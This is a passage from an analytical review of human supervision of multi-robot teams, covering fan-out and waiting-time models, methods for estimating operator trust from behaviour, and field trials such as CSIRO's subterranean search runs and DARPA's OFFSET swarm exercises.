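Crandall and Cummings tested these estimates with 12 people who supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze whose layout they discovered as they went. The operator chose each robot's destination and could redraw its route. To let a robot pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining camera images. The team gained one point for each object fetched and lost one for each robot still in the maze at the end.

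Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but no more with eight. The largest teams collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although some of these lay deeper in the maze. Operators also lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six. The right number within that range depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object, since larger teams collect more objects but lose more robots.

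The formula did not predict this reliably. Its estimate rose almost in line with the size of the team the researchers measured. The estimate was in the right range when they measured teams of six or eight robots, but too low when they measured smaller teams. Interaction time contributed little to this, as it was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but neglect time was much longer in the larger teams (p < 0.001).

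Part of the reason is that robots in larger teams travelled farther to reach their goals, but operators also behaved differently. With few robots, they had time to spare and "tended to micro-manage", changing a robot's goal or route when it seemed to be moving erratically. The robots sometimes explored unknown passages in search of a shorter route, which could well have looked like wandering. With more robots, operators left each one alone until it arrived. Measured neglect time therefore reflects the operator's choices as well as the robot's abilities. An operator who distrusts a robot and interrupts it early will shorten its neglect time, and the formula will give a lower fan-out for the same robot.

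### Robots that wait

The formula also assumes that the operator reaches each robot the moment it needs help. In the example above, a team of six would keep the operator busy all the time, leaving no spare time if an interaction was slow or two robots stopped at once.

If the operator in the example supervises eight robots, serving them all takes 160 seconds, but each is ready for attention again after 120, so each waits 40 seconds per cycle. At any moment, five robots are working alone, one has the operator's attention and two are idle. The operator gets no more work from eight robots than from six, which is one possible explanation for the plateau in the maze.

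Robots also wait because the operator has not noticed that they need help, or takes time to decide which to serve. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme call the time between one interaction and the next "switching time". It includes both choosing a robot and watching them all, because separating the two would require knowing what the operator intends. In the maze, warnings beside each robot's button showed which robots needed attention, but Crandall and Cummings estimated that operators still chose the best robot to serve less often as the team grew.

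Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a robot works alone for 100 seconds, needs 20 seconds of attention and waits 20 seconds for it, counting the wait lowers the fan-out from 6 to 100/40 + 1 = 3.5. In the maze, this version of the formula gave similar estimates whichever team size the measurements came from, but they were below the observed range.

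One reason may be that the formula treats waiting as a fixed amount of time for each robot, whereas much of it comes from having too many robots and would disappear with a smaller team. In the eight-robot example, the 40-second wait gives a fan-out of 2.7, although six robots would have kept working without any wait. The formula is more useful as a warning that robots are losing time than for choosing the size of a team.

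In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 people supervise a simulated team of different kinds of vehicle. They found that when an operator's utilization was higher, vehicles waited longer because of lapses in the operator's attention. This makes overload worse than simple queueing would suggest, because a busy operator has more robots in the queue and also takes longer to notice them.

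The study shows an association between utilization and waiting, but difficult moments in a mission could have raised both. Donmez and colleagues built the relation into a simulation of the operator and vehicles, which then reproduced their data more accurately and gave better predictions for teams with a different make-up. The better predictions suggest that the relation holds beyond the teams they studied, though they don't prove that being busy caused the delays.

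Waiting can also depend on the order in which the operator serves the robots. If each task takes three seconds, and one drone will leave its target area in four seconds and another in seven, the operator can finish both tasks only by starting with the first drone. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested a display that showed which of six drones to serve first. Thirty people used both this display and a conventional one. They completed 97.3 per cent of 170 short tasks with the new display and 95.4 per cent with the conventional one, a difference of about three tasks. Eye measurements also suggested that the new display lowered their workload.

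The new display had other additions, such as colours that marked drones with little time left, so the gain may not have come from the advice about order. Lim and colleagues define fan-out as the time available for all tasks divided by the time the operator needed for them, so their figures can't be compared with estimates based on neglect time. Because they kept the number of drones at six throughout, their experiment can't show how much larger a team the display would allow.

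### What distrust costs in robots

None of these experiments measured how much fan-out falls when operators trust the automation less, but the illustrative figures below show how large the effect might be. They start from the same robot, which works alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Fan-out is the length of the robot's cycle divided by the operator's time per cycle, ignoring waiting time.

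| What the operator does | Operator's time per cycle | Length of cycle | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the robot only when it needs help | 20 s | 120 s | 6.0 |
| Adds one 5-second correction | 25 s | 125 s | 5.0 |
| Adds 10 seconds of watching, without intervening | 30 s | 120 s | 4.0 |
| Adds one 20-second spell of manual driving | 40 s | 140 s | 3.5 |
| Adds two 20-second spells of manual driving | 60 s | 160 s | 2.7 |

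A quick correction reduces the number of robots an operator can supervise by one, while a single spell of driving reduces it by more than two. Distrust therefore lowers that number much less in a system that lets operators correct the plan than in one where they have to take over a robot.

Monitoring reduces the number of robots the operator can supervise by two, even though it doesn't involve touching the controls. With four robots, the watchful operator in the table has no free time, but the logged utilization would be only 67 per cent because it leaves out monitoring.

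The table also leaves out any benefit from the extra interventions. If 20 seconds of driving puts a robot on a better route, the robot may work alone for longer afterwards. To keep fan-out at six, its total time alone in each cycle would have to double from 100 to 200 seconds. That would be hard to achieve, but the purpose of the mission is to find victims rather than to keep fan-out high. An operator who guides four robots well may find more victims than one who leaves six to a poor planner. The consenters in the prompting experiment changed about a third of the plans and still found more targets than the obedient operator.

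### The 70 per cent threshold

Cummings and colleagues judge that the consenters, at 44 per cent utilization, were well below the 70 per cent at which performance can begin to suffer. They attribute the 70 per cent figure to Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and to a 2010 chapter by Cummings and Nehme on supervisory control in networked military settings.

That is a narrow basis for a general limit. Pilots can keep flying safely while they wait for an air traffic controller's instruction, whereas a robot that waits may stop working or run into trouble. The chapter concerns supervisory control, but it comes from the same group of researchers. The prompting experiment provides little evidence that performance falls above 70 per cent utilization, because the later paper reports utilization only for the best performers, who were far below that level.

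Queueing theory gives a reason to expect trouble as utilization rises, but no reason to expect it to begin at 70 per cent. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and the time needed to deal with each one varies widely. If U is utilization as a proportion, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

wait = IT × U / (1 − U)

With an average interaction of 20 seconds, a request waits 20 seconds at 50 per cent utilization, 47 seconds at 70 per cent, 80 seconds at 80 per cent and 180 seconds at 90 per cent. The wait rises more steeply as utilization increases, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. The highest acceptable utilization depends on how long a robot can safely wait. The waits would be shorter in a small team, because a robot already in the queue can't make another request.

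Monitoring may matter just as much, because an operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time has only 30 per cent left for it. That could be plenty if the robots report their own problems, but far too little if the operator has to find victims on 24 camera feeds. In the search mission, operators seem to have spent at least 70 per cent of their time on manual driving alone, yet pairs that drove for longer explored more of the building, which doesn't suggest that performance falls sharply at 70 per cent.

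A planner with nothing better could still use the figure as a safety margin. Each robot of the kind in the earlier examples adds about 17 percentage points to the operator's utilization. Four robots would keep the operator busy 67 per cent of the time and five 83 per cent, so the rule would allow four instead of the theoretical six. People who staff real fleets must choose a similar margin, but they can base it on their own records of how long robots wait and what the delays cost.

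### Robots left alone for lack of time

Distrust can add to an operator's workload, but an overloaded operator may have no time to act on that distrust. For example, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each of eight robots can return to a given robot only once every 160 seconds. If the operator wants to correct that robot after 50 seconds, they have no time to do so, and the log shows the same undisturbed run as if they trusted the robot completely.

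The maze experiment shows how misleading it could be to infer trust from the rate of intervention. Operators left robots alone for much longer in large teams than in small ones, although the robots followed the same rules in both. A researcher using that measure would conclude that people trusted the robots more when they had eight of them. Crandall and Cummings measured neither trust nor rated workload, so the experiment can't show what operators thought. The longer journeys account for some of the difference, and some operators may have learned that the robots managed well enough without them. But lack of time is at least as good an explanation, particularly as operators with large teams also lost more robots.

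A manager may mistake few interventions for a sign that operators are comfortable and assign them more robots. The operators then intervene even less, which seems to confirm the decision, while robots wait longer and faults go unnoticed.

Operators' behaviour when their workload falls can help to separate the two explanations, because a person who trusts the robots should continue to leave them alone, while a person who was too busy should start to intervene. In the reconnaissance study, operators spent a fairly steady share of their time on interventions even as the mission required less work. Lack of time therefore probably did not limit their interventions early on. The comparison is imperfect because there may have been less to correct by the end, and tired operators may do little with free time.

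A more direct test would give the same people different numbers of identical robots and ask them to rate their trust during each mission. Hartzler and colleagues' route-advice experiment had the elements of this test, since the same people supervised four drones in some missions and eight in others. If operators with the same trust rating accept more suggested routes without reading them when they supervise eight drones than when they supervise four, the extra acceptances are more likely due to lack of time than to trust.

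## Estimating trust from behaviour and simulating it

Hartzler and colleagues' operators rated their trust every 30 seconds, which is tolerable in a 12-minute mission but would require 960 ratings in an eight-hour shift. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that frequent or mentally taxing self-reports can disrupt the work. Since the system usually logs every intervention, researchers have tried to estimate trust from the log while the robots are running. The system could then explain the robots' behaviour when trust drops, or warn an operator who trusts them too much.

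An intervention is ambiguous evidence of trust because it can have several causes. Williams and colleagues had 51 people each supervise a ring of simulated robots that searched a square region 50 kilometres across for 30 survivors. The operator set the width of the ring with a slider. A wide ring moved faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. An operator who narrowed the ring might have distrusted the search, but might also have noticed several possible survivors ahead, decided to confirm old sightings before looking for new ones, or wondered what the slider would do. The logged slider movement would be the same in each case. A long gap between interventions is just as ambiguous, because the operator may have been busy.

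### Reading trust from steering commands

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated trust from the way an operator steered a swarm during a search. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn it more rewards. The inverse method starts from someone's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. If an operator keeps correcting the swarm when it scatters but leaves it alone when it moves in good order, the method assigns a higher reward to the orderly state. They used the rewards inferred from a single demonstration to predict the operator's trust from the swarm's visible features.

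They also tried to distinguish interventions caused by distrust from those caused by a change of goal. Operators steered the swarm by drawing a line on the screen in the direction they wanted it to go. Short lines seemed to correct the swarm's heading, whereas long ones seemed to send it to a new area, so only short lines counted as signs of distrust.

*A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Li, 2019) applied the same rule to 20 people who each supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. Any line shorter than 317 pixels counted as a correction. Participants set every heading in the manual mode, a search algorithm set them in the automatic mode, and participants could switch between the two in a mixed mode. They rated their trust on a slider from −10 to +10 at least every 30 seconds.

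Ratings were slightly lower when operators drew short lines, averaging 3.4 for short lines and 4.0 for long ones in the mixed mode, and 4.8 and 5.1 in the manual mode. Li reports both differences as highly significant, but the tests have more than a million degrees of freedom, apparently because they treat each sixtieth of a second as a separate observation. In the manual mode, operators may also draw a short line to correct their own last command rather than a mistake by the swarm. Line length is therefore a weak guide to distrust, and it doesn't help identify curiosity or better local knowledge.

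### One estimator step by step

Li's estimator is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Here the hidden quantity is the operator's trust, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every second, the filter receives two sets of numbers:

- Events (u): how many times the operator switched modes, the system switched modes and the operator drew a short line.
- Changes on the display (z): whether the number of targets found, the spread of the robots' headings and the area covered by the swarm rose (+1), fell (−1) or stayed the same (0).

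It then updates the estimate in two steps:

x′(k) = x(k−1) + B·u(k−1)

x(k) = x′(k) + K·[z(k−τ) − C·x′(k)]

The first step adjusts the last estimate for what the operator or the system has just done, with B giving the effect of each kind of event. The second step compares the display of τ seconds ago with C·x′, the display predicted at that level of trust. K determines how far the difference moves the estimate. The delay τ, about ten seconds in the fitted models, allows for the time people need to take in what a swarm is doing.

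Suppose the estimate is 0.60 and the operator draws a short line, for which B is −0.04. The first step lowers the estimate to 0.56. The swarm found a target ten seconds earlier, so z is +1. If C is 0.05, the predicted z is about 0.03. If K is 0.03, the difference of 0.97 between the actual and predicted z raises the estimate by 0.03, to 0.59. This value is the output and the starting point for the next second.

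The filter could not have shown that short lines go with higher trust, because Li restricted B for those lines to between −0.1 and 0. Li also assumed that switching to manual control lowers trust and switching to automatic control raises it, so the fitting determined only the size of these effects. The data on switches don't clearly support opposite effects. Trust averaged 1.9 when operators switched modes themselves and 4.0 when the system did, but each average combines switches to manual and to automatic control.

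### How accurate the estimates are

Li fitted a separate model to each person in each mode, using two five-minute trials, and tested it on the same person's third trial. The table compares the models' typical error (root mean square) with that of two earlier methods. An error of 0.1 corresponds to two points on the slider.

| Mode | Li's estimator | Inverse reinforcement learning | OPTIMo |
|---|---|---|---|
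| Manual | 0.101 | 0.159 | 0.264 |
| Mixed | 0.107 | 0.148 | 0.233 |
| Automatic | 0.116 | 0.174 | 0.245 |

OPTIMo is a Bayesian network that Xu and Dudek designed in 2015 for an operator who takes over a single drone when it fails. It uses takeovers and reports of whether trust has just risen or fallen, but Li's data had few takeovers and no such reports. The error reductions of up to 39.6 per cent in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* closely match the gap between the last two columns, so they probably come from the same unequal comparison.

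Li gave the estimator each person's average rating from the first two trials, but did not test how well that average alone would predict ratings in the third. This would have been a better benchmark, since the average would do well for anyone whose ratings stayed fairly steady. In the automatic mode, operators could neither steer nor switch, so the estimator had no behaviour to use, yet its error was only slightly higher. This suggests that the earlier ratings may account for much of its accuracy. Li concludes that the swarm's appearance is the most influential factor in trust. That may be right, but a good starting estimate could also explain the small difference in error.

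Li also did not test the estimator on new operators. A new operator would have to rate their trust through ten minutes of practice in each mode, so the method reduces the number of ratings without eliminating them.

Williams and colleagues try to shorten this stage by grouping people. Their model updates trust from the robots' performance, with different coefficients for good and bad performance, so trust can fall faster than it recovers. They fitted the model to individuals, then grouped people whose trust carried over from one moment to the next in similar ways. The system would then only have to work out which group a new operator belongs to. They conclude that the group models "may be suitable" for monitoring trust with few self-reports.

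Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, estimated trust in one robot from behaviour alone, and the estimates tracked participants' own ratings. Most participants were more likely to intervene when estimated trust was low, particularly in complex tasks, but a rule based on this pattern would be wrong for the rest.

### Estimating trust in several robots

With several robots, an estimator can track trust in each robot or in the whole team. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) gives each robot a separate hidden trust value and updates it with a Bayesian network, which uses past performance and faults to calculate how likely each level of trust is. Operators may not actually trust each robot separately, since Shaw's uninformed students judged their drones as a group.

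Another approach ignores interventions because they are ambiguous. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) estimates trust from the robot's record, using a Beta distribution with parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). In a simple version, each success adds to a and each failure adds to b. If a is 6 and b is 4, mean trust is 0.60. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, one success raises the mean to 0.64 and one failure lowers it to 0.50. The model also produces trust inertia, because each new result changes the mean less as a and b grow.

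However, this works only if the operator has seen the results. With 24 camera feeds, the estimate could fall because of failures the operator never noticed. Operators can also learn about a robot from each other. *TIP* (2023) therefore includes both direct and indirect experience of each robot, and predicts trust with less error than a model using only direct experience. Such a model might suit the pairs in the search mission.

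### Robots that adapt to estimated trust

Many of these projects aim to let robots change their behaviour before the operator has to correct them. Fewer corrections would free the operator's time, but would help the mission only if the corrections were unnecessary. Steering seems to have helped in Li's experiment, where the swarm found an average of 74.3 targets in manual mode, 66.4 in mixed mode and 55.6 when the search algorithm worked alone. Trust ratings were almost unrelated to the number of targets found (correlations from −0.08 to 0.14). A swarm that moved in tidier formation to gain trust might therefore have discouraged operators from steering without finding any more targets.

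In *Synthesized Trust Learning from Limited Human Feedback for Human-Load-Reduced Multi-Robot Deployments*, Pang, Huang and Liu (2021) had ten volunteers watch flights of six simulated drones, rate their trust in each flight on a five-level scale and say which of two flights they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these answers from the drones' speed, formation and variation in heading. They claim that their method reduces interventions and cognitive load for people working with the drones, but the volunteers never corrected the drones, and "reduced workload" meant that fewer ratings were needed to train the network.

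Even that reduction was modest. With 60 ratings, 20 of them for flights that the method had generated to be informative, the network predicted trust levels with 80 per cent accuracy, about five points better than with 60 ordinary ratings. In a separate comparison, adding 40 preferences to 60 ratings raised accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent for trust levels and from 87.5 to 92.5 per cent for preferences. But 60 ordinary ratings gave about 75 per cent accuracy for trust levels in the first comparison and 70 per cent in the second. The two set-ups appear identical, yet their results differ by as much as the gains. Pang and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions are for new people, and did not test whether drones that adapt to the predictions find victims faster.

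*Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments* (2021) counted how many interventions a system needed to learn which of three styles of motion, "aggressive", "medium" or "reserved", a user preferred. Twenty volunteers helped to define the styles. Fewer interventions meant that the robots adopted the preferred style sooner. That style might still have been wrong for the mission, since a user who likes cautious robots could end up with a slow search.

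Systems that correct faults arguably deserve more trust. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), each robot gives more weight to information from trusted neighbours than from faulty ones. The researchers measured the swarm's accumulated error as well as people's trust, so they could check whether its behaviour had improved too. In *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that correcting a faulty swarm raised people's trust in it, but not to the level for a normal swarm.

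Two other projects measured mission results. Lucas (2019), in *Multirobot Confidence And Behavior Modeling*, converted signs of the operator's attention into a confidence value for each robot, which the robots used to adapt their behaviour. Average confidence was linked to search performance and efficiency, although good operators may pay more attention to their robots. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) used trust models to assign tasks in teams of two, five and ten people with equal numbers of robots. It reports that one of the six models improved success rates, completion times and error rates. These improvements are more relevant evidence than a fall in corrections, but they concern who gets each task rather than when one operator intervenes.

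*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) proposes matching a robot's autonomy to the operator's trust, inferred from the timing of events within the team. This could be dangerous if the operator overtrusts the robot, because the robot would gain autonomy when the operator was least likely to catch its mistakes.

### A simulation in which the worst robots had the most trust

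*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates both people and robots, five of each, working through a stream of tasks for 2,000 steps of about a minute each. Each person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises after successes and falls after failures, with a gain rate of 1.5, a loss rate of 2.0 and an "asymmetry factor" of 1.5 that gives failures extra weight. Communication and transparency also affect trust. The paper lists these constants but not the complete equation. The simulated people share tasks with the robots, so the model doesn't represent one operator deciding when to intervene.

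Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Mean trust at the end | Change | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.20 | +18.2 | 63.78% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.60 | +12.6 | 56.96% |
| High Workload | 70% | 50 | 61.36 | +11.4 | 50.86% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.62 | +8.6 | 50.76% |
| Unreliable Robot | 40% | 70 | 73.23 | +3.2 | 33.41% |

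Trust ended highest with the least successful robots, but it also started at 70 in that scenario, compared with 20 for the most reliable robots. The final ranking mostly follows these starting values. Kalluri interprets the high final trust as a sign that sustained interaction with unreliable automation can inflate trust. However, trust rose most with the most reliable robots and least with the least reliable, although the scenarios also differed in other ways, such as transparency.

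It is still odd that trust rose when two tasks in three failed. If 33 of 100 observed tasks succeed, the successes add about 50 points at the stated rate and the failures subtract 134. Losses would then be 2.7 times gains, even without the extra weight for failures, but in the simulation they were only 0.55 times gains. Something besides task results must have been adding trust, probably the robots' messages, since communication had the second-largest effect on trust after reliability. People might conceivably come to trust a failing robot that keeps them informed, but a simulation can't provide evidence of this when its author wrote the rule for how trust changes.

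Kalluri calls the framework "empirically-validated" in the paper's subtitle. Kalluri compared eight simulated correlations with those in a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, and four fell within the published confidence intervals. The simulated correlation between reliability and trust was 0.59, compared with 0.60 in the meta-analysis. However, Kalluri had also used the meta-analysis to set the gain rate and asymmetry factor, so this was not an independent test. Kalluri's study also had no human participants, whereas Clare tested his model's predictions on real operators.

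The simulation also failed to reproduce the meta-analysis's asymmetry ratio of 1.50, since total losses of trust averaged only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri treats the mismatch as a finding about when asymmetry appears, but an unrealistic update rule would explain it equally well.

Kalluri also concludes that teams can perform well with low trust, because the Trust Recovery scenario had the highest productivity. But its robots were 90 per cent reliable, and reliability largely determined productivity in the model. The simulation also provides little information about workload, because utilization was between 99 and 100 per cent in every scenario, including the one with twice as many initial tasks. Starting every scenario at the same level of trust would remove the most obvious problem. Kalluri could then compare the simulated changes in trust with repeated ratings from real operators, such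 as those Li collected.

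## Field trials and working fleets

To measure what an operator adds, researchers need a comparable mission in which nobody intervenes. This is easy to run in a simulator, but physical robots have to make a second full run over the same ground, with staff following in case one falls over. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made six such comparisons in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners had used the same system to tie for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition organised by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Operators in the competition supervised robots that searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects.

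### Search missions with and without an operator

The first four of the study's 16 missions were one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. All four had an operator, so they don't include the comparison. Robinson and colleagues analysed the logs afterwards and found that operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours, mostly to send them into new areas. They credit this with two additional finds. Because the operators had done so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed them at all.

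The other 12 missions lasted 30 minutes each and took place over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. Each day, staff rearranged fences and barrels to make a new course and hid 16 objects in it, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. The team scored a point for every object it identified and located to within five metres. Most missions used two tracked vehicles and one Spot, a four-legged robot, and two missions used a second Spot.

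Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs. On each course, each operator first completed a run in which he could intervene freely, then watched one in which he could not. The robots still depended on him a little in the second run, because their detectors gave so many false alarms that he had to check every detection before submitting it.

| Pair of missions | Objects found when the operator could intervene | Objects found when he could not |
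|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which apparently includes two objects from a run in which time had already expired. On either count, most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the second course. An obstacle had narrowed a passage there, and without an operator the robots did not explore the area beyond it. Safety staff also had to stop one robot that had pulled on a temporary fence. The operator who watched this run thought the robots had needed only to be driven briefly past the obstacle or given a couple of waypoints (points on the map to head for).

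The average gain of about two objects per mission is misleading, because in three of the six pairs the operator added nothing to the score and in one he doubled it. This suggests that intervention helps a lot at a few moments and very little the rest of the time, although six pairs are too few to rule out chance. The robots also covered more ground with intervention, 17,714 square metres in total compared with 15,937 without. There were two safety events with intervention and three without, a difference too small to mean anything.

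Operators rated mental, physical and time demands significantly higher when they could intervene than when they could only watch, but did not rate their performance significantly better. They were also slower to deal with the robots' discoveries. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they could intervene, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds.

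Robinson and colleagues conclude that supervising the robots delays the operator's response to them. That is likely, but the order of the runs probably exaggerates the delay. The run without intervention always came second, so the operator was checking pictures of objects he had already seen in the same places.

### What the operators learned by watching

When free to intervene, operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. (The paper gives the share of time as 7.6 per cent in one place and 1.25 per cent in another.) They used "directed autonomy" for 70 per cent of mission time. In this mode, an operator assigns a task or marks an area as a priority, and the robots work out which of them should go and by what route.

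In interviews, the operators called their involvement minimal, perhaps because marking an area takes only a moment. But a mark can affect where robots go for many minutes afterwards, so the number of interventions and the time spent on them would both understate the operators' influence.

The operators gave sensible reasons for intervening: to save time, to get a robot through a narrow gap, to keep one away from dangerous ground, or to search a promising area first. They saw driving a robot as a last resort because it took all their attention. Other reasons had less to do with the robots. One operator mentioned panic as time ran out, and one said he had wanted to intervene more because earlier robot trouble had put him in a bad mood.

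The clearest case of harm came from an earlier cave run. One operator recalled that he and his colleagues took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy, and that they made robots roll over and damaged them. Nobody can say whether the robots would have stayed upright by themselves, but his account is a rare first-hand report of distrust leading directly to a damaging intervention.

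Both operators said that watching the robots work alone had raised their opinion of them, even though they already had experience of 100 runs. That experience had not taught them this because an operator who corrects a robot never finds out what it would have done next. If the mission then goes well, the correction appears to have been necessary. Watching without being able to intervene lets operators see what the robots do uncorrected, and one operator recommended it for training new people.

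But a single run is weak evidence, as the second course shows. One operator saw the robots match his own score of 14 and concluded, "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The other saw the same kind of robots find seven objects on the same course and concluded that they had needed help. Both conclusions were reasonable given what each operator had seen. An operator would have to watch quite a few runs before his trust reflected how often the robots get stuck rather than whether they got stuck that day.

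The finding that trust changed also rests on interviews with two people, at least one of whom had helped to set up the experiments. They said they expected to intervene less in future, but the pairs of missions were not designed to test whether they did.

### Experts waited longer than novices

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. The study simulated a single robot, but it used CSIRO's own exploration software and tunnel maps based on real missions. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 intermediates with moderate knowledge of robotics, and five experienced operators.

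All participants watched the same four recordings of a robot exploring a tunnel. In each, the robot eventually failed in a way the researchers had planned, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage or going back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants could intervene once per recording by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

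Novices intervened significantly earlier than either of the other groups, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

The experts also chose better waypoints, which pointed the robot away from the trap. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck. The robot covered significantly more ground after experts or intermediates intervened than it did alone. The difference was not significant when novices intervened (p = 0.13), and some of them made matters worse.

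In one scenario the robot did better alone than with people's help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. Most of the others had presumably already used their one intervention on something that didn't need it.

Participants' confidence in their interventions was a poor indicator of their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated it at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at only 4.2, though eight participants gave no rating. Since novices were about as confident as experts, their haste might mean that they trusted the robot less, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure, or that they could not tell a robot that was stuck from one that was replanning.

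The small number of experts is not the only reason to treat the results with some caution. The tests treat the 108 interventions as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The overall test of area covered was only just significant (p = 0.036), which is hard to reconcile with the far stronger differences reported between pairs of groups. It is unclear whether novices did worse because they intervened too soon or because they chose poor waypoints. The researchers could separate these explanations by simulating the novices' waypoints at the moments when experts intervened.

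Allowing only one intervention probably encouraged patience too, since a participant who used it early could not intervene if a worse problem came up. With several robots, patience would have a further advantage, because the operator would not have to attend to robots that free themselves. But when a robot really is stuck, it loses time while the operator waits to be sure.

Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than have to notice the problem themselves. Jiang and colleagues report that this preference was especially strong among novices, although expertise had no significant effect on it. One of the operators in Brisbane had wanted something similar. He learned that a robot's motor had failed only when he got round to checking that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

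### One commander and more than a hundred robots

The operators in Brisbane each supervised three or four robots, and one of them thought four was probably the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can supervise a hundred. Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground vehicles into mock towns on army training sites.

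In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two trained "swarm commanders" took shifts directing the robots through a virtual-reality headset. The swarm had 130 robots, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*.

The commander could supervise so many robots because most commands did not concern individual ones. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started it by pressing a button. During the mission, the commander could add a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes.

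Drones also arranged their own replacements when their batteries ran low. Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview with Adams, gives the battery life of a typical commercial drone as about 20 minutes. With 60 such drones in the air, one would need replacing every 20 seconds on average, so a commander who had to arrange each replacement would have had no time for anything else.

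The fan-out formula assumes that every robot needs its own share of the operator's attention, so it is of little use for a swarm like this. Ten robots surveying one building may take no more attention than three. The number of separate tasks in progress would probably predict the commander's workload better than the number of robots.

Adams and colleagues estimated that workload continuously, using an algorithm that combined sensor readings of cognitive, speech, auditory and physical workload with modelled values for visual workload. The algorithm classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, yet they write in their abstract that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

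The two statements are compatible if the episodes were short. In the interview, Adams describes spikes of three to five minutes, typically in very stressful situations such as a day with winds of 29 miles per hour. In a three-hour mission, 3.2 per cent would be just under six minutes, or one or two such spikes. In earlier exercises, Adams had only asked commanders to rate their workload every ten minutes, which could easily have missed such a spike.

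The commander's workload rose while preparing a tactic and dropped once the robots received it. Starting the mission plan did not visibly change workload. Much of the work had therefore shifted to the period before the mission, when people wrote and tested the plan, and measurements that begin at launch do not include it.

The claim that one person can supervise a hundred robots also needs qualifying because it leaves out everyone except the person giving commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a report from another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and the support staff who deployed and maintained the robots. On that team, the "swarm commander" set objectives and revised the plan but did not command the swarm directly.

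The trials also provide little evidence about trust, because robots often lost radio contact behind buildings and commanders then had to leave them alone whether or not they trusted them. The completed missions show that the commanders coped, which had been in dispute. Measuring how much their interventions contributed would take a comparison like the one in Brisbane.

### Robotaxis that ask for confirmation

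In all of these trials, the operator usually decided when to intervene, but in a robotaxi fleet the car often starts the contact. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but they can send a request to a remote employee when they meet an unusual situation. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, a repost of a December 2025 news report, the employee then sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the car's sensors have detected.

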